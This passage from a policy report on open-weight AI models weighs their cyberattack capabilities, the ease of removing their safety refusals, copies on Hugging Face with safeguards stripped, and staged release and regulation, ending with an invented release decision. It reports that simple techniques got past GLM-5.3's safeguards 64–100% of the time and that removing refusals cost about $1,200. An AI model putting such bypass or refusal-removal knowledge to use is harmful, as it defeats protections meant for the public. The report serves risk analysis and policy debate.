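AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In July it looked as though they might not match it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. The most severe outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best hosted models did it on about 20 tasks on average.

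Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. Anthropic tested it and found that it could build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Vonk also reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on a second test, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for GLM-5.2. On these tests, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with the April jump in under five months.

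Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to treat its warning with some caution. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, though it trailed the leading hosted models.

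These models had weak safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. According to Vonk, removing the safeguards altogether cost about $1,200. Someone who wants to attack computers with these models therefore gains at most some convenience from direction removal.

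Strong test results have not yet led to a visible wave of attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, observed that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

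### Thousands of modified copies

Few people need to remove refusals themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the site's total in late November at 3,273,389 public model repositories, which would make the tagged ones about 0.2%.

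That share is a poor measure of risk, which could be higher or lower than it suggests. Many of the 6,500 are probably variants of the same few originals, and tags don't show how many people use a model or why. But the count misses modified models without those tags, and one good copy of a capable model is enough for everyone who wants it.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive hacking. It left similar models up and did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals has no single purpose. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose 2024 paper established the removal method, described himself as "a bit torn".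 Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but said this was clearly different from mass distribution.

Some downloaders also become victims. Faisal describes two "uncensored" models, uploaded in November, that carried a hidden program for taking over the user's computer.

### Why a release is final

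OpenAI was able to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update but, as Casper and colleagues point out, could not have recalled gpt-oss. A developer can stop offering the download, and AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this as a way to slow a model's spread. The developer can also publish a safer replacement. Careless users might switch to it, but an attacker who prefers the faulty version will keep it.

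Governments also cannot shut down a model that thousands of people have already copied, as they can a hosted one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two hosted models worldwide, citing a reported jailbreak and national security concerns. The company disputed the decision but complied within hours, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

A release can't be undone, which also protects users. A hospital that builds a service on an open-weight model knows that the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or quietly change its behavior, an assurance that Anthropic's customers didn't have in June.

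### Openness, caution and what each side gets right

An open-weight model can run entirely on the user's machines, which matters to anyone with confidential records. Users can also adapt it to a language or task the developer neglected. Researchers need the weights for much of the work on steering and refusal that this report covers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 gave independent safety researchers a nearly state-of-the-art model to study.

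Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices also help attackers, but they are a minority of users.

Releasing weights also affects who controls the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The article presents the dispute as one between Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who urges caution. Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models and has announced its purchase of Hugging Face, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

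The argument for caution applies mainly above some level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three leading developers could not rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon. The developers released the models anyway, with tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Someone who runs downloaded weights can avoid all of these protections. Bengio and colleagues also call the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature, so a developer who needs such protections to sell access to a model safely has no good equivalent for an open release.

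Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they open an advanced model. They warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety, since each new model can do more than earlier ones. That is a fair reply to Lambert's kind of evidence, but it also makes the standard hard to meet, because no developer can prove that a capable model will never help anyone do serious harm.

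Much of the disagreement disappears for weaker models. Releasing a model that can translate, summarize and write ordinary code brings the benefits of openness at little extra risk if the model adds nothing to what an attacker can already download. The decision is harder for models near the frontier in cybersecurity or biology.

### Releasing in stages

Özcan and colleagues favor tiers of access between fully closed and fully open. A developer might begin by hosting the model, give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Waiting makes sense when

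p × L > b × t

where p is the chance that waiting will reveal a flaw serious enough to stop the release, L is the net loss from having released the flawed model, b is the monthly benefit of open weights over hosting, and t is the number of months. Suppose L is 300, b is 5 and the trial lasts three months. Waiting costs 15. If p is 10%, it avoids an expected loss of 30 and is worth doing, but if p is 2%, it avoids only 6. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them, but the formula shows why delay is easier to justify for an unusually capable model than for a routine one.

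Delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws, a benefit the formula leaves out. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If defenders fix a flaw before a comparable open model appears, that model's users can't exploit it on updated machines.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's cyber skill and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also described several protections, including screening requests and monitoring the model's work,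 but those two work only where someone chooses to run them.

Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but not to update most of the world's software. A hosted trial of any length also doesn't test the main danger of an open release, because customers can't edit the weights. AISI therefore particularly emphasizes audits with full access, in which testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would before the developer decides whether to release the weights.

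### What the rules required

Özcan and colleagues reviewed the European Union's rules in July 2025. The AI Act covered both open-weight and closed general-purpose models, and a new voluntary code of practice set out how developers could comply. Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the code emphasized safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model.

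In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had introduced safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. The United States then had voluntary guidelines for managing risk but no enforceable federal framework specific to open-weight models. A White House adviser wanted the country to lead in developing these models. Both the European code and this American position predate the cyber advances of 2026.

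National rules have limited reach, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and anyone in the world can then download it. Licenses are no substitute for such rules. Meta's license prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Government testing has also come late. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after those weights were out. The results could help defenders prepare but could not influence either release.

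### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights. It tests Heron's skill in hazardous biology and in cyberattacks, scoring each refusal as zero. For each field, it sets a maximum score, above which it expects the model to give a novice serious help. It also tests Egret, the best open-weight model already available.

| | Biology | Cyberattacks |
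|---|---|---|
| Heron as shipped | 4 | 31 |
| Heron after direction removal | 48 | 31 |
| Heron after fine-tuning | 55 | 44 |
| Egret as downloaded | 40 | 30 |
| Egret after the same fine-tuning | 53 | 33 |
| Company's limit | 60 | 40 |

If the company looked only at the models as shipped, Heron would seem far safer than Egret in biology and no worse at cyberattacks. Direction removal shows that Heron's low biology score came from refusals. It doesn't change its cyber score, because Heron was not refusing those tasks. Fine-tuning then adds skill in both fields.

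An attacker could fine-tune either model, so the fair comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions. Heron scores 2 points higher than Egret in biology, which may be noise, and 11 points higher in cyberattacks. Comparing the fine-tuned Heron with Egret before fine-tuning would have shown a 15-point difference in biology and made biology look like the main problem.

The decision should depend on Heron's ability to help with cyberattacks. If the company releases the weights, Heron will be the first publicly available model above the company's limit for that ability. Making refusal harder to remove would not help, because refusal isn't what keeps users from the dangerous skill. The company could instead host Heron and offer it to defenders first. It could also let outside auditors repeat the fine-tuning, since Heron scored 4 points above the limit and that difference could be a measurement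 error.

Now suppose six months later a competitor publishes a model that scores 44 on cyberattacks after fine-tuning. Heron would then add nothing to what attackers can already get, so a company that considers only marginal risk, the difference its own release makes, would publish it. A company that considers absolute risk would still withhold it, because Heron remains above the limit.

Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to a single decision, because withholding a model protects no one from an equally good one that is already public. But if every company reasons this way, capability can rise gradually without any single release looking dangerous. Starting from Egret's 53 in biology, four releases that each add 2 points would reach 61 and pass the limit. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. If only one company follows this advice, it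 may lose customers and influence to competitors without making anyone safer, so a limit on absolute risk works best when several developers agree to it or a government enforces it.
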